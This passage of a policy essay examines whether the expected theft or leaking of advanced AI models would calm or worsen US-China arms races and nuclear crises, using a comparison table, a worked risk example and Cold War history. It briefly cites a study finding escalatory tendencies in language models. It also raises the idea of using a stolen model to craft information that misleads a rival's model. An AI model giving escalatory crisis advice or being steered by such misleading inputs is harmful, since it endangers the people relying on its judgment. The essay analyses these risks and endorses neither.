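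*America is still beating China in the AI race*, a 2026 essay in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, also favours a comfortable American lead and argues that it would make China more likely to cooperate on safety. The Cold War offers little support for this argument. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It agreed to limit its strategic missiles in 1972, after it had caught up. Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors was a major reason for the 1946 refusal, so the comparison is only suggestive.

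The essay warns that a country with much better AI might be able to hack its rival while blocking the rival's own hackers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate in kind. A threat to answer emptied bank accounts with nuclear weapons would hardly be believable. If that is right, a leak that gave the weaker side the same model might restore its ability to retaliate. This is a better reason to think a leak could calm a crisis than the idea that advantages don't last, because it explains what would deter the attacker. But the weaker side's hackers would still have to be able to work after an attack on their own networks, as Wohlstetter argued about bombers, and equal models don't guarantee that.

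The table includes the forum argument as well, since it is the most direct claim that expected leaks are calming.

| Claim | Stability it concerns | Mechanism | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum argument: expected theft reduces the urge to rush | arms-race stability | the loser soon has a copy, so winning is worth less | what happens when theft brings a distant rival level |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: a state that races may not get far enough ahead to dominate | arms-race stability | rivals steal, copy or sabotage the leader's work | how much of the effect comes from theft |
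| *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: espionage could make an advantage short-lived | unclear, either the balance of power or crisis stability | spies copy what the leader builds | whether a copy protects anyone's forces, and what happens before the theft |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: keeping models from terrorists comes before keeping them from superpowers | none directly | threats restrain superpowers but not terrorists | whether a superpower would keep a stolen model safe |
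| *Situational Awareness*: theft would force a reckless race | arms-race stability, which theft would damage | the leader loses its time for caution | how rivals behave when they expect theft, and whether a long lead provokes an attack |

### Does a calmer race also calm crises?

Someone who thinks leaks are stabilizing could reply that the distinction makes little practical difference, because whatever slows a race will also make crises safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't make this argument, but they do say that a race raises tension between the rivals, makes cooperation less likely and leaves less time to negotiate or reduce nuclear risks. If theft slows the race, it should ease all of these problems. Acton's view that arms races and crisis instability have a common cause also supports the argument.

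The defence is partly right. The yearly risk of war depends on the chance of a severe crisis and the chance that such a crisis ends in a first strike. Suppose that a fast race brings a 10 percent chance of a severe crisis each year, and that one crisis in 20 ends in a strike. The yearly risk is then 0.5 percent. If leaks slow the race and halve the chance of a crisis, the risk falls to 0.25 percent. But if the leaked model also exposes both sides' missiles, so that one crisis in five ends in a strike, the risk rises to 1 percent. In this example, the leak makes war less likely overall only if fewer than one crisis in 10 ends in a strike.

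So the defence works for a model that has little effect on what the two sides' forces can do to each other, such as one mainly good at designing drugs or writing business software. It works even better for a model that helps hide forces, since crises then become rarer and safer. It fails if the leak's direct effect on forces is bad enough to outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and a leak has mixed effects on each. One is that autonomous weapons could do great damage, or attack command systems, without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. A slower race would delay such weapons, but a leak could give a second country the software to run them. Another is that AI could locate nuclear forces. A slower race would leave more time to develop decoys and better hiding places, which is probably the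 best argument that leaks are stabilizing, but the extra time would help little if spies stole the finished tracking system before these countermeasures were ready.

The remaining danger is that governments could rely on AI for decisions in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), which found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in the language models of the time. If two governments took advice from copies of the same model, both might get the same bad advice at the same time. A government with a stolen copy could also use it to look for information that would mislead its rival's model. A slower race would give both governments more time to find such faults, but this would help only if they used the time for testing.

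A calmer arms race doesn't reliably prevent crises either. In May 1972 the superpowers signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world because it feared that the Soviet Union was about to send troops into the war between Israel and Egypt. Soviet leaders decided not to raise their own alert level in response. By then neither side could have hoped to disarm the other, which made it much easier to wait. The agreements hadn't prevented the confrontation, though they may have helped the two governments manage it by giving them more practice in dealing with each other.

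The defence also has a timing problem, because expected theft slows a race through budgets and plans, which take years to change, while a stolen model can affect a crisis within weeks. Even if leaks made both races and crises calmer in the long run, the first few could make crises more dangerous before either government had cut its spending. The defence is therefore strongest when both governments have long expected leaks and have already hidden their forces well. It is weakest for a single secret theft of a model that can find missiles, because that theft would not slow anyone's building and could put a second government in a position to strike.
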